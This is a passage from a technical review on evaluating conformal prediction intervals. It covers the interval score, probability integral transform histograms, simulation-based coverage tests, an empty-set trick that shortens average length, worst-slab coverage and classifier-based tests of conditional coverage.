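| Localised conformal prediction (Guan) | Rank of the original score among those of similar inputs | Equal | Yes |

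Min and colleagues also explain the last column. Marginal coverage holds if each input's average weight is one after normalisation. Weights centred on Hore and Barber's random point meet this condition, but weights centred on the new input generally don't when the data's density varies.

Their main theorem bounds the error in conditional coverage by three terms. Score-estimation error comes from a score that differs from the one unlimited data would give. Calibration error comes from having few calibration examples, or few with substantial weight. Mismatch error remains when the weighted calibration scores have a different distribution from the scores at x.

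The constant band's coverage is off by 10 percentage points on both the quiet and noisy halves. This error comes entirely from mismatch, so more calibration data would not reduce it. Local weighting reduces mismatch but raises calibration error because it relies on fewer examples. A score with the same distribution at every input removes the mismatch without local weights, so an accurate network can achieve the same result with far less data than calibration alone would need.

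### How much the impossibility result matters

Because of the impossibility result, many researchers aim for coverage within groups instead of at every input. Barber and colleagues suggest that patients may not need coverage over arbitrary subgroups, only over people similar to themselves. Angelopoulos and colleagues likewise recommend conditioning on events that occur many times in the data. These guarantees hold even with a poor network and a strange distribution, but someone has to choose the groups, and any group left out has no guarantee beyond the general bounds.

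Others can reasonably regard the result as a worst case. The proof requires a method to allow for a patient with a blood pressure of 10,000 even when all similar patients have normal readings, and few doctors would accept infinite intervals to cover that case. In ordinary problems, similar patients have similar distributions, and an accurate network can come close to conditional coverage. Barber and colleagues show, for example, that if the noise has the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution at every input and the estimated mean converges to the truth, their intervals for a limited class of regions approach the shortest valid ones.

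This second reading correctly describes performance, but it does not restore the guarantee. The theorem rules out short intervals for any universally valid method even on smooth data, so a method that gives short intervals there must fail on some other distribution. We cannot tell from the data which case applies, because a change confined to the gaps between examples would not appear in the data. With many input variables, the gaps are large, and the method may need more data than anyone has even when the distribution is smooth. For this reason, *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* keeps marginal calibration as its main method and treats local calibration as an extension for smooth problems with few input variables.

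A user can act on both readings by taking the score from a network that estimates the spread well and calibrating within a few important groups. This calibration can guarantee coverage in those groups even if the network is wrong. Barber and colleagues leave open whether one method could provide coverage in very small regions when the distribution is well behaved and still provide marginal coverage when it is not.

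## What do the usual test-set measures show, and what do they miss?

No method can guarantee coverage at every input, so users have to judge intervals by testing them. Most tests report a few averages over one held-out test set. *SPACR* (2026), which proposes a new way to train networks for conformal intervals, reports coverage and the mean and median interval length. *conformalForecast* (2026), a software package for time series, also computes the interval score, which combines coverage and length in one number.

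### Coverage, length and the interval score

Suppose a network predicts a normal distribution for the blood pressure of each of five test patients. The table gives the equal-tailed 90% intervals. The last column gives F̂(y|x), the probability the network assigned to pressures at or below the observed one.

| Patient | Interval | Outcome | Coverage indicator | Length | Interval score | F̂ at the outcome |
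|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 to 130 | 127 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 100 to 150 | 108 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 112 to 124 | 126 | 0 | 12 | 52 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 124 to 156 | 137 | 1 | 32 | 32 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 124 to 140 | 135 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.73 |

The empirical coverage is the mean of the coverage indicators, here 80%. If the true coverage is c and the n test points are independent, the standard error of the empirical coverage is √(c(1 − c)/n). At c = 0.9, this is 13 percentage points for five patients and 0.95 percentage points for 1,000. A network with a true coverage of 90% will therefore usually have an empirical coverage between 88% and 92% on 1,000 test points.

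The average interval length is 24. *SPACR* uses the median as its main measure because a few very long intervals can dominate the mean. But a network could double the length of its longest 40% of intervals, which probably belong to the hardest inputs, without changing the median.

Neither coverage nor length means much alone, since very long intervals always cover and very short ones are always precise. The interval score, which Winkler introduced in 1972, is the length of the interval plus a penalty for a miss:

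(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from the outcome to the nearer end, if it lies outside).

At α = 0.1, each unit between an outcome and its interval adds 20 to the score. Patient 3's interval is 12 units wide and the outcome is 2 units above it, so the score is 12 + 40 = 52. The average over the five patients is 32, and lower is better. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) writes the same score as 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of the two ends. For patient 3, the losses are 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 for the lower end and 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 for the upper end, which gives 20 × 2.6 = 52. A quantile's pinball loss is lowest on average at its true value, so the true quantiles at each input give the lowest average score.

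The interval score is therefore a better guide than average length. The table uses the earlier example with a quiet half (noise with standard deviation 1) and a noisy half (standard deviation 3).

| Rule | Marginal coverage | Average length | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional intervals | 90% | 6.58 | 8.25 |
| One constant interval | 90% | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Smallest average length | 90% | 6.27 | 8.58 |

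Someone who looked only at coverage and length would choose the last rule, which covers only 84% of outcomes on the noisy half. The interval score ranks the conditional intervals first.

The interval score also improves when predictions are more accurate, which can make up for intervals that are too short. Suppose one network's errors are normal with standard deviation 1, and its 90% intervals are ±1.25, which cover only 79% of outcomes. Its average score is 4.52. A second network, whose errors have standard deviation 1.1 and whose intervals are the right length to cover 90% everywhere, scores slightly worse, at 4.54. Sluijterman and colleagues make the same objection to log-likelihood. Dropout matched or beat two older methods by that measure on ten data sets, but it also had the smallest prediction errors on nine of them, so the comparison does not show whether its uncertainty estimates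 were any better.

Allen and colleagues separate these effects by splitting the average score into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

The uncertainty term is the score of one constant interval whose ends are quantiles of the test outcomes. To get the discrimination and miscalibration terms, Allen and colleagues recalibrate the intervals on the test data, assuming that outcomes tend to be higher when both ends of the interval are higher. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated intervals score than the constant interval, and miscalibration is how much better they score than the original intervals. Allen and colleagues recommend at least 500 test points for this.

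They applied the split to eight methods on three data sets, and every method had approximately the right coverage. But on the smallest data set, which covers the achievement of school pupils in Tennessee, most methods scored worse than the constant interval. The constant interval had a small advantage because its ends came from the test outcomes themselves, of which there were only 433. Still, a user who saw only the coverage would not suspect that the predictions might be worse than giving every pupil the same interval. The methods did better on the two larger data sets, where quantile networks, with and without conformal correction, had the shortest intervals and the best scores.

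The miscalibration term measures errors in coverage given the interval, not given the input. If patients with more variable outcomes and patients with less variable outcomes receive the same intervals, too little coverage for the first group can still cancel out too much coverage for the second.

### Coverage at every level

A network that estimates the whole distribution gives an interval for every α, so a coverage plot can compare actual with intended coverage at each level. The curve should follow the diagonal. Where the curve falls below it, the intervals are too short. Haußmann and colleagues point out that a model can have correct coverage at one level and incorrect coverage at others, which a test at 90% alone would miss.

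We can draw the plot from the last column of the five-patient table alone. An equal-tailed interval contains the outcome exactly when F̂(y|x) lies between α/2 and 1 − α/2. The 50% intervals therefore cover patients 1, 4 and 5, whose values lie between 0.25 and 0.75, so their coverage is 60%.

The probability integral transform is F̂(y|x) evaluated at the observed outcome. If the predicted distributions are correct and the outcome is continuous, the histogram of these values is flat. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, explain how to interpret other shapes. A hump in the middle indicates distributions that are too wide, a U shape often indicates distributions that are too narrow, and a slope indicates bias. With 20 bins, the share of outcomes in the 18 central bins is the coverage of the 90% intervals.

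The histogram also shows which side the misses fall on. For example, the 90% interval from the normal distribution fitted to exponential outcomes covered 93% of them, which looks acceptable. But F̂ is already 0.16 at the smallest possible outcome, so the first three of 20 bins would be empty.

Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 histogram bins generally adequate, and *Forecasting* (2020) advises care with the number of bins when the test set is small. With 100 test points and 20 bins, each bin would contain five points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so even a perfect network's histogram would look quite uneven.

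### A forecast that ignores the input

Suppose a forecaster gives every patient the same distribution, that of blood pressure in the whole population. Let F be its distribution function, continuous and strictly increasing. For any u between 0 and 1,

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = u,

so the transform is uniform. The histogram is flat and the coverage plot follows the diagonal exactly, although the forecaster has not looked at a single measurement.

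Gneiting and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated cases. Each input was drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each outcome from a normal distribution centered on the input with standard deviation 1. They compared four forecasters. The first knew the true distribution, and the second ignored the input. The third mixed the true distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted up or down by 1. The fourth, based on an example by Hamill, was wrong every time because it either shifted the true distribution up or down by 0.5 or made it too wide.

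| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average length of 90% intervals | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Ignores the input | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |
| Mixed with a shifted copy | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |

All four histograms were essentially flat. Hamill's forecaster does deviate from flatness, but by at most 0.32 percentage points in the share of outcomes below any level, and detecting that would take roughly 100,000 test points. Length and likelihood clearly favour the true distribution, as does the interval score. When Allen and colleagues repeated the simulation with 1,000 outcomes, the true distribution had an interval score of 4.23 and the forecast that ignores the input had 5.92. By chance, the true distribution had lower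 coverage in their sample, 88% compared with 91%.

A forecast that ignores the input and always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes also passes a stricter calibration test. The test, described in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026), requires that the outcomes follow the predicted distribution among all cases that received the same prediction. This forecast gives every case the same prediction, and the outcomes of all cases together follow that distribution. According to *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), forecasts that are calibrated in this sense differ only in the information they use.

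Gneiting and colleagues recommend choosing the most concentrated forecasts among those that are calibrated. This rule can select the wrong forecasts if the calibration test is inadequate. They construct forecasts that pass the histogram test and have a smaller average variance than the true distributions, so someone relying on that test would choose them over the true distributions.

### How errors cancel on a single test set

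In 2021, Sluijterman and colleagues argued that researchers cannot establish the quality of an uncertainty method from one test set. Their best-known objection is that over-coverage and under-coverage cancel out, as they do for the constant band. Their example is a weather forecaster whose 90% temperature intervals cover 85% of winter days and 95% of summer days.

Tuning makes such cancellation more likely. In the usual dropout method, the researcher sets the noise variance and can easily adjust it until coverage on some held-out data is right. If the test set resembles those data, coverage there will also be right, even if the intervals are too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

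Errors in the estimates of noise variance and model variance can also cancel. Suppose the noise variance is 9 and the model variance is 4. A method that estimates them as 12 and 1 gets the correct total of 13, so its 90% prediction intervals are right. But its 90% confidence interval for the mean is half as long as it should be and contains the true mean only 59% of the time. This matters to a physicist who wants to know the function behind noisy measurements, and to anyone who uses model uncertainty to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

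The remaining problem is that a network's errors at different inputs are related, because they come from the same weights. Sluijterman and colleagues show this with a simple model, y = ax plus noise. A researcher estimates a from the training data and uses a perfect procedure to construct a 95% confidence interval for it, say from 1.9 to 2.3. Multiplying both ends by x gives the interval for the function at x, which is 19 to 23 at x = 10. The function lies inside the interval at every test point if the true a is 2, and outside it at every test point except x = 0 if the true a is 2.4. Apart from x = 0, the interval therefore covers either all the test points or none, however many there are. To see that the procedure succeeds 95% of the time, the researcher would have to repeat it on fresh training data.

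Prediction intervals are less affected, because each test outcome has its own independent noise. The effect can still be large when training data are scarce. In a revised version of the paper, Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a straight line to 25 simulated points, built the textbook 80% prediction interval and measured its coverage on 500 test points. The interval is exact for this model, but over 500 repetitions its coverage ranged from 58% to 92%. The standard error from 500 test points is only 1.8 percentage points, so most of the variation came from the training data.

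They conclude that coverage cannot be tested on a single data set. That is true when judging a method, but a large test set measures the average coverage of one trained network, which is what a hospital that has already trained its network wants to know.

### Simulating outcomes from a known function

Sluijterman and colleagues propose to generate the data, so that the true distribution is known at every input. Their test has five steps:

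1. Choose a true function μ(x) and a noise distribution, for example normal with standard deviation σ(x).
2. Fix a set of test inputs.
3. Simulate a training set, train the network and construct the interval from l(x) to u(x) at every test input. Repeat this 100 times.
4. For each test input, average the coverage over the 100 repetitions. With normal noise, the coverage in one repetition is Φ((u(x) − μ(x))/σ(x)) − Φ((l(x) − μ(x))/σ(x)), so there is no need to simulate test outcomes.
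5. Square the difference between this average and 1 − α, and take the mean over the test inputs.

The result, the squared coverage error, has two parts:

(average coverage − (1 − α))² + variance of coverage across inputs.

The usual measure shows only the first part. In the example with two halves, the constant band's coverage is 10 percentage points too high on one half and 10 too low on the other, so the first part is zero and the second is 0.01.

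In their main experiment, Sluijterman and colleagues compared dropout with a bootstrap of 50 networks, using 1,000 training points and a target coverage of 90%. The true function was (2x − 1)³ for x between −0.5 and 0.5, and the noise had standard deviation 0.1 + x². The bootstrap covered 86% of test outcomes on average and dropout 83%, so the bootstrap did better on the usual measure. But dropout did better on squared coverage error, with 0.005 against 0.011 for the bootstrap.

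Dropout's average shortfall of 7 points contributes 0.0049, almost all of its error, so its coverage was too low by a similar amount across inputs. The bootstrap's average shortfall of 4 points contributes only 0.0016, and the rest of its error comes from variation in coverage between inputs, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

Dropout's even coverage may have been partly luck. Dropout and the bootstrap both assumed constant noise, so only the estimated model uncertainty could make their intervals longer where the noise was stronger. In the revised paper, published in 2024, Sluijterman and colleagues replaced this version of dropout with one that estimates the noise at each input. The bootstrap's average coverage was again slightly closer to 90%, and dropout again had a much smaller squared coverage error, this time because it could adjust its intervals to the noise.

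In another experiment, Sluijterman and colleagues drew 250 training inputs mostly from two regions, leaving few near zero. Dropout's prediction intervals covered 83.1% of test outcomes and the bootstrap's covered 86.8%, so dropout looked better against the 80% target. But the bootstrap's confidence intervals widened near zero, as they should where data are scarce, while dropout's narrowed.

### A simulation based on Boston house prices

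Sluijterman and colleagues based a simulation on real data from 506 Boston neighbourhoods to make the test more realistic. They trained a random forest to predict house prices and treated its predictions as the true function. A second forest, trained on the squared errors of the first, gave the true noise variance. They then kept the real inputs and simulated new prices from normal distributions with these means and variances.

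In most of the simulations, average coverage for both methods was slightly above the 80% target. But at almost every neighbourhood, the prediction intervals were too long or too short. The squared coverage error was 0.034 for the bootstrap and 0.029 for dropout, so coverage at a typical neighbourhood was off by 17 or 18 percentage points.

The confidence intervals were worse. Their squared coverage error was 0.147 for the bootstrap and 0.042 for dropout, which correspond to square roots of about 38 and 20 percentage points. Dropout had the smaller error, but its intervals were much longer, averaging 0.88 compared with 0.38 for the bootstrap. In many neighbourhoods, the bootstrap's intervals missed the true function most of the time.

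### What simulation costs and how realistic it is

Simulation requires training the method again for every data set. Testing a bootstrap of 50 networks over 100 repetitions means training 5,000 networks, and Wu and Politis's grid method, with 200 grid points and 500 repetitions, requires 100,000 for each setting. Wu and Politis left one version of their method out of the simulations because they lacked the computing resources. Researchers need to repeat the training across data sets only when they test a method.

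Averaging over 100 trained networks can also hide errors. If half of the networks have 100% coverage at an input and the other half have 80%, the average matches the 90% target, but a user gets only one network. *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (2024) avoids this by measuring the coverage of one fitted model. It simulates 1,000 outcomes at each test input and averages the absolute difference between the share covered and the target. Even intervals with exactly 90% coverage at every input would show an average difference of about 0.8 percentage points because of sampling error.

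Whether simulated data represent real problems depends on how researchers generate the data. Simulating outcomes from a simple formula gives researchers full control, but real outcomes may behave very differently. The Boston simulation preserves the real inputs and their correlations, which are hard to imitate. But its true function changes in steps, as a random forest's predictions do, which may put networks at a disadvantage. Its noise is normally distributed, which suits the bootstrap and dropout methods because they assume normality. Sluijterman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other noise distribution and call for a shared set of simulations so that researchers can compare methods fairly.

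Physicists have an advantage when an established theory can supply the true function. Haußmann and colleagues describe multiclosure tests, in which particle physicists generate many synthetic data sets from a known model and repeat the entire analysis on each. Physicists use these tests mainly to look for bias, but they could use the same data sets to check coverage.

In their revised paper, Sluijterman and colleagues also suggest splitting a very large real data set into one test set and 100 training sets. This shows how much average coverage varies between training sets. It does not measure coverage at individual inputs, because each test input still has only one outcome. If the 100 networks are nearly identical, the fraction of their intervals that contain that outcome is close to 0 or 1 at each input. With 90% marginal coverage, the squared coverage error is then about 0.09 for both the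 conditional intervals and the constant band.

### Shortening the average by returning nothing

Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, show that a worthless change to a method can shorten its prediction intervals on average without reducing their coverage. In their example, two doctors predict recovery times for patients, 60% of whom recover within 4 years and 80% within 5. The first doctor tells everyone 0 to 4 years, which is right 60% of the time. The second tells a random three quarters of patients 0 to 5 years and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. These predictions are also right 60% of the time (0.75 × 80%), but their average length is 3.75 years instead of 4.

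In general, the method returns an empty set or a single point with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it returns an interval with the lower non-coverage level

α′ = 1 − (1 − α)/p,

where p is between 1 − α and 1. Coverage is then p(1 − α′) = 1 − α, as before. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.98, 2% of patients get nothing and the rest get 91.8% intervals.

Whether this shortens the average depends on how quickly intervals grow with coverage. Let G(u) be the average length at coverage u. The change shortens the average if

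p · G((1 − α)/p) < G(1 − α).

A value of p close to 1 will achieve this if the slope of G at 1 − α is smaller than G(1 − α)/(1 − α), the average length per unit of coverage. For normal errors with standard deviation 1, the slope at 90% is 9.7 and the length per unit of coverage is 3.7, so the trick makes the intervals longer on average. Min, Lu and colleagues prove that it always fails for normal errors. It works for the earlier distribution with two equal peaks at 10 and 30, where the slope is 22.8 and the length per unit of coverage is 27.9. The interval already spans the gap between the peaks, so a little more coverage adds little length. The average length falls only from 25.13 to 25.06.

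Min, Lu and colleagues tested the trick on ten real data sets with a constant-width conformal method. To imitate a poorly specified model, they added a constant of 5 to 20 to the outcomes. This constant accounts for most of the length of the resulting intervals and also creates the gap that the trick exploits. The trick reduced the average length by 3% to 5% on four data sets and by about 1% on another four. Of the two Facebook data sets, one showed a tiny reduction and the other a tiny increase. A researcher would normally notice and remove such a constant error, so these results show that the trick can work on real data, but not that it would often help an ordinary network.

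The trick can also preserve conditional coverage. The random choice does not depend on the input, so if the original method has the right coverage at every input and every level, the altered method has coverage p(1 − α′) = 1 − α at every input. The altered method would get a perfect result in a simulation test that averages over the random choice. When coverage is uneven, the trick can make it look better. With p = 0.98, applying the trick to the constant band raises coverage on the noisy half from 80% to 82% and lowers it on the quiet half from almost 100% to 98%, though in this case the average interval becomes longer.

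### Detecting the trick

As a remedy, Min, Lu and colleagues propose also measuring interval stability. The researcher runs the method repeatedly on the same input with the same calibration set, computes the variance of the interval's length, and averages this variance over inputs. The result is zero if the method always returns the same interval. For the trick, it is p(1 − p) times the average squared length of the nonempty intervals.

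Positive instability does not prove that a method uses the trick, since retraining a network also changes its intervals. When Min, Lu and colleagues retrained the spread estimator of a localised conformal method, its instability ranged from 0.01 to 1.41 across the ten data sets, compared with 0.58 to 1.26 for the trick, and was higher than the trick's on two of them. They therefore present the measure as a supplement to coverage and length, to help identify why a method's intervals are shorter.

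The interval score may be a simpler safeguard, because it penalises a single point that is far from the outcome. In the example with two peaks, returning the point 20 for 2% of patients gives each of them a score of about 200 and raises the average score from 27.0 to 30.5. The median length also helps when all the intervals have the same width. At α = 0.1, fewer than 10% of the intervals can be empty, so the median is the length of the widened intervals and goes up.

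Interval stability would miss a deterministic version of the trick. A method could give an empty interval to every patient whose recorded weight ends in certain digits. Repeated runs would return the same interval for the same patient, so the stability measure would be zero. The patients with empty intervals would have no coverage, but they would be spread so evenly across ages and sexes that coverage by age or sex would look normal. A simulation that computes coverage at each test input would find them.

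## How can coverage at individual inputs be tested?

Estimating coverage at a single input with a standard error of two percentage points would take about 225 outcomes at that input, but a test set usually contains only one. Practical tests therefore combine coverage indicators from many test points, and the choice of points determines which coverage failures a test can detect.

### Coverage by group

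The most direct approach is to divide the test inputs into groups and compute the coverage in each. The groups can be categories such as age bands, or clusters of nearby inputs from an algorithm such as k-means. If C_g is the share of outcomes covered in group g, and there are G groups, the average group gap is

(1/G) · Σ_g |C_g − (1 − α)|.

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes the average distance between each group's coverage and the target as one of the most commonly used measures. It estimates the average distance between the coverage at an input and the target if the groups are equally large and each covers a tiny region but still contains many test points. With many input variables, no realistic test set is large enough for groups to be both that small and that well filled.

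Small groups produce a gap by chance. Suppose the true coverage is exactly 90% at every input and each group has 50 test points. The observed coverage of a group then has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. The formula ignores the sign of the errors, so they don't cancel, and the average gap is about 0.033. Bringing it below 0.01 takes almost 600 test points per group.

Average coverage over a large group can hide failures within it. In the earlier example with a quiet half and a noisy half, the constant band has 90% coverage in any group with equal numbers of quiet and noisy patients. K-means easily produces such groups because it measures distance over all the input variables, most of which may be unrelated to the noise.

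Some researchers report only the lowest group coverage. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) uses the difference between the highest and lowest coverage among ten clusters of about 750 points, which also penalises over-coverage. Even perfect 90% intervals would show a difference of about 3.4 percentage points by chance.

A researcher can use simulation to estimate how large a gap to expect by chance. If conditional coverage were perfect, the coverage indicators would be independent draws that equal 1 with probability 0.9, whatever the inputs. The researcher replaces the real indicators with such draws many times and recomputes the measure each time. This gives the distribution of the measure for perfect intervals on the same test inputs.

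### The worst slab

Researchers can measure worst-slab coverage without choosing groups in advance. For a direction v and two numbers a and b, a slab is the set of inputs x with a ≤ vᵀx ≤ b. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage in any slab that holds at least a share δ of the test points, where δ is often 10%. In practice, researchers search a random sample of directions.

Taking a minimum biases the result downward. The observed coverage C_s of a slab s chosen in advance is right on average, but the search picks the slab where bad luck was greatest:

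E[ min_s C_s ] ≤ min_s E[ C_s ].

Even when conditional coverage is perfect, measured worst-slab coverage falls below the target of 1 − α. Braun and colleagues confirmed this by drawing coverage indicators independently of the inputs. The shortfall grew as they added input variables.

Lengthening every interval can shrink the worst-slab gap, although Feldman and colleagues use the gap to prevent methods from improving their scores this way and state that it stays fixed. For example, widening the constant band from ±3.85 to ±5 raises coverage on the noisy half from 80% to 90% and overall coverage from 90% to 95%, so the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 5.

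To remove the bias, a researcher can find the worst slab on one part of the test set and measure its coverage on the rest. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tried both versions in *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026). The split version often gave values very close to the target, and they preferred the biased one because it reveals more potential failures. This reason is weak, since the biased version also gives low values when there is no failure. On seven of their nine real data sets, the best method scored between 74% and 80%. Braun and colleagues measured 79% for perfect intervals in a simulation with eight input variables and 1,500 test points. We therefore can't tell from Zhou and colleagues' scores whether the best methods still had any failures, though comparisons between methods on the same test points are still useful.

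### Interval length and outcome

Grouping test points by the length of their intervals avoids the problem of many input variables, because length is a single number. Feldman and colleagues, who penalise dependence between coverage and length during training, also use the strength of that dependence as a test. Their simpler measure is the absolute correlation

|Cov(L, V)| / √(Var(L) · Var(V)),

where L is the length and V the coverage indicator. If coverage is 85% for short intervals, 100% for medium ones and 85% for long ones, the correlation can be zero. With enough data, their other measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, detects this pattern too.

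None of these tests can detect the constant band's uneven coverage, however large the test set is, because all the band's intervals have the same length.

Grouping by outcome gives false alarms. If every outcome has a standard normal distribution, the correct 90% interval is ±1.64. A group of outcomes above 1.64 then has zero coverage, even though the intervals are correct. Grouping by outcome comes from work on fairness, where researchers compare the coverage of different protected groups at the same outcome. That comparison can be useful, but it does not test coverage given the input.

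### Local tests of the whole distribution

For a network that estimates the whole distribution, a researcher can also check the probability integral transform locally. If the estimate F̂ is right and the outcome is continuous, then

P( F̂(Y|x) ≤ u | X = x ) = u for every u between 0 and 1.

The usual histogram of probability integral transform (PIT) values checks coverage only on average over the inputs. A local test chooses a grid of values for u between 0 and 1. For each u, it labels each test point 1 if its PIT value is at most u and 0 otherwise, then trains a model to predict the label from x. If the predictive distribution is correct at a given input, the predicted probabilities plotted against u should follow the diagonal. Repeating the fit with random uniform numbers in place of the PIT values shows how far the curve strays by chance.

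In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, where outcomes are normally distributed around x, the forecast that ignores the input has a flat overall histogram. But at x = 1, only 16% of outcomes fall below the predicted median, instead of half. The 90% interval still covers 91% of outcomes at x = 1, so testing 90% coverage there would reveal almost nothing wrong. At x = 2, coverage drops to 63%.

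### Predicting the misses

A classifier can learn how a probability depends on the input, so Braun and colleagues use one to test conditional coverage. They train a classifier h to predict the coverage indicator V from the input x. If coverage is 1 − α at every input, x contains no information about V, and no classifier can do better on average than the constant prediction 1 − α. If a classifier beats this constant on points it was not trained on, conditional coverage fails.

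The measure is the excess risk of the target coverage,

E[ ℓ(1 − α, V) ] − E[ ℓ(h(X), V) ],

where ℓ is a proper loss, meaning that its average is smallest when the prediction is the true probability. With squared loss, the average loss of a prediction q at x is (q − c(x))² + c(x)(1 − c(x)), where c(x) is the coverage at x. The last term is the same for both predictions and cancels, which leaves

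E[ (c(X) − (1 − α))² ] − E[ (c(X) − h(X))² ].

The excess risk is the squared coverage error minus the classifier's squared error. It therefore cannot exceed the squared coverage error, and the two are equal only if the classifier is exactly right. A bad classifier makes the excess risk too small or even negative.

Braun and colleagues recommend a version that estimates the average absolute deviation, E|c(X) − (1 − α)|. Each test point contributes

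sign( h(x) − (1 − α) ) · ( V − (1 − α) ).

At α = 0.1, a point for which the classifier predicts more than 90% coverage adds 0.1 if the interval covers the outcome and −0.9 if it misses. For a prediction below 90%, the signs are reversed. The average contribution at x is |c(x) − 0.9| if the prediction is on the correct side of 90% and −|c(x) − 0.9| if it is on the wrong side, so the classifier only needs to get the side right. For the constant band in the two-halves example, a classifier that always picks the correct side gives 0.10, the true average deviation. One that is wrong for a fifth of the patients in each half gives 0.06.

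This version also connects the test to the moment conditions of Gibbs and colleagues, under which E[f(X)(V − (1 − α))] is zero for every function f if conditional coverage holds. The test sets f to 1 where the classifier predicts over-coverage and −1 where it predicts under-coverage, then measures how far the expectation is from zero. Braun and colleagues show how to construct other losses, one for any convex function of coverage that is zero at the target and nowhere negative.

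### Cross-validation, and the two directions of error

A classifier must not be scored on its own training points. If it memorised every miss, it would report a deviation of 0.18 even for perfect 90% intervals. Cross-validation avoids this while still using every test point:

1. Compute the coverage indicator of each test point.
2. Divide the test points at random into five equal parts.
3. For each part, train a classifier on the other four and use it to predict coverage in that part.
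4. Compute each point's loss under the constant prediction minus its loss under the classifier, and average over all points.

The lower bound holds in expectation, so a single estimate can exceed the true deviation by chance. For the absolute version, each point's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so with 1,500 test points the standard error is roughly 0.008. Trying many classifiers and reporting the largest result would also invalidate the bound, because it favours estimates that are high by chance.

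The result splits into over-coverage and under-coverage. To measure over-coverage, the researcher raises every prediction below 1 − α to 1 − α before computing the loss, and to measure under-coverage, lowers every prediction above 1 − α to 1 − α. Braun and colleagues checked the split by testing perfect 90% intervals against a target of 80%. As expected, they found over-coverage of about 0.10 and almost no under-coverage.

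However, splitting absolute deviations into over-coverage and under-coverage reveals little when the intervals' marginal coverage is right. Average over-coverage minus average under-coverage equals marginal coverage minus the target, so the two averages must then be equal. Squared loss is more informative. Suppose the target is 90%, and coverage is 95% for nine tenths of the patients and 45% for the rest, so marginal coverage is right. The absolute deviations contribute 0.045 in each direction, but the squared under-coverage is nine times the squared over-coverage, which reveals a severe shortfall in a small group.

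### Eight input variables, one of which matters

Braun and colleagues compared the tests on simulated data with eight input variables, each uniform between −1 and 1. The outcome was normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation, 0.5 + |x₁| + x₁², depended only on the first variable. They applied the tests to constant-width conformal intervals, calibrated on 3,000 examples, and to perfect intervals built from the true quantiles. Coverage of the constant-width intervals falls from almost 100% where x₁ is near zero to about 66% where x₁ is −1 or 1. The table gives the results for 1,500 test points.

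| Measure | Constant-width intervals | Perfect intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Excess risk, absolute deviation | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Excess risk, squared deviation | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Average group gap | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Lowest group coverage | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Gap between groups by length | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Correlation of coverage and length | 0.000 | 0.019 |
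| Hilbert-Schmidt criterion | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gap between groups by outcome | 0.341 | 0.186 |

The true average deviation of the constant intervals was 0.098, and the classifier's estimate was 93% of that. Its estimate of the average squared deviation was somewhat lower than the true value of about 0.011.

The group gap is almost the same for bad and perfect intervals, and chance explains both values. Braun and colleagues' grouping method sets the number of clusters near the fourth root of the number of test points. If they used it here, they had about six groups of 250 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 0.015. Chance also explains the correlation of 0.019 for the perfect intervals, since 1,500 unrelated pairs have an average absolute correlation of 0.02. A user who relied on the correlation would choose the constant intervals.

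The older tests improved only slowly with more data. With 5,000 test points, the group gap was still nearly the same for both kinds of interval. With 50,000, worst-slab coverage was still too low for the perfect intervals.

The example suits a classifier because the coverage failure depends smoothly on one variable. Braun and colleagues also tried a harder case, with noise three times as strong in ten narrow strips, each covering 2% of the range of x₁. With 3,000 test points, a boosted-tree classifier still tracked the drops in coverage, but k-means grouping did not.

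### Which classifier to use

Every classifier gives a lower bound, so a larger estimate is better on average. Braun and colleagues used this to compare seven classifiers on eight real data sets. They trained a model for the mean on 40% of each data set, built constant-width intervals with another 10%, and tested the intervals on samples of various sizes from the remaining half. The table shows each classifier's estimate as a percentage of the largest estimate from any classifier on the same data set at any test size, averaged over data sets and sizes.

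| Classifier | Absolute deviation | Squared deviation | Seconds per 1,000 test points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL (pretrained network) | 72.7% | 54.0% | 16.0, on a graphics chip |
| RealTabPFN (pretrained network) | 72.1% | 49.7% | 9.2, on a graphics chip |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 70.3% | 49.0% | 20.2 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 68.9% | 46.4% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67.3% | 36.9% | 4.4 |
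| Extremely randomised trees | 66.5% | 30.3% | 3.4 |
| K-means groups | 33.7% | 10.5% | 0.2 |

Even the best classifier's average is well below 100% because it includes small test sets. K-means groups recover only about half as much of the absolute deviation as the other classifiers do. The choice among those other classifiers has little effect on the absolute deviation recovered but much more on the squared deviation, which requires accurate probabilities. Braun and colleagues suggest LightGBM as the default because it is nearly as good as the pretrained networks and much faster.

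### A benchmark of conformal methods

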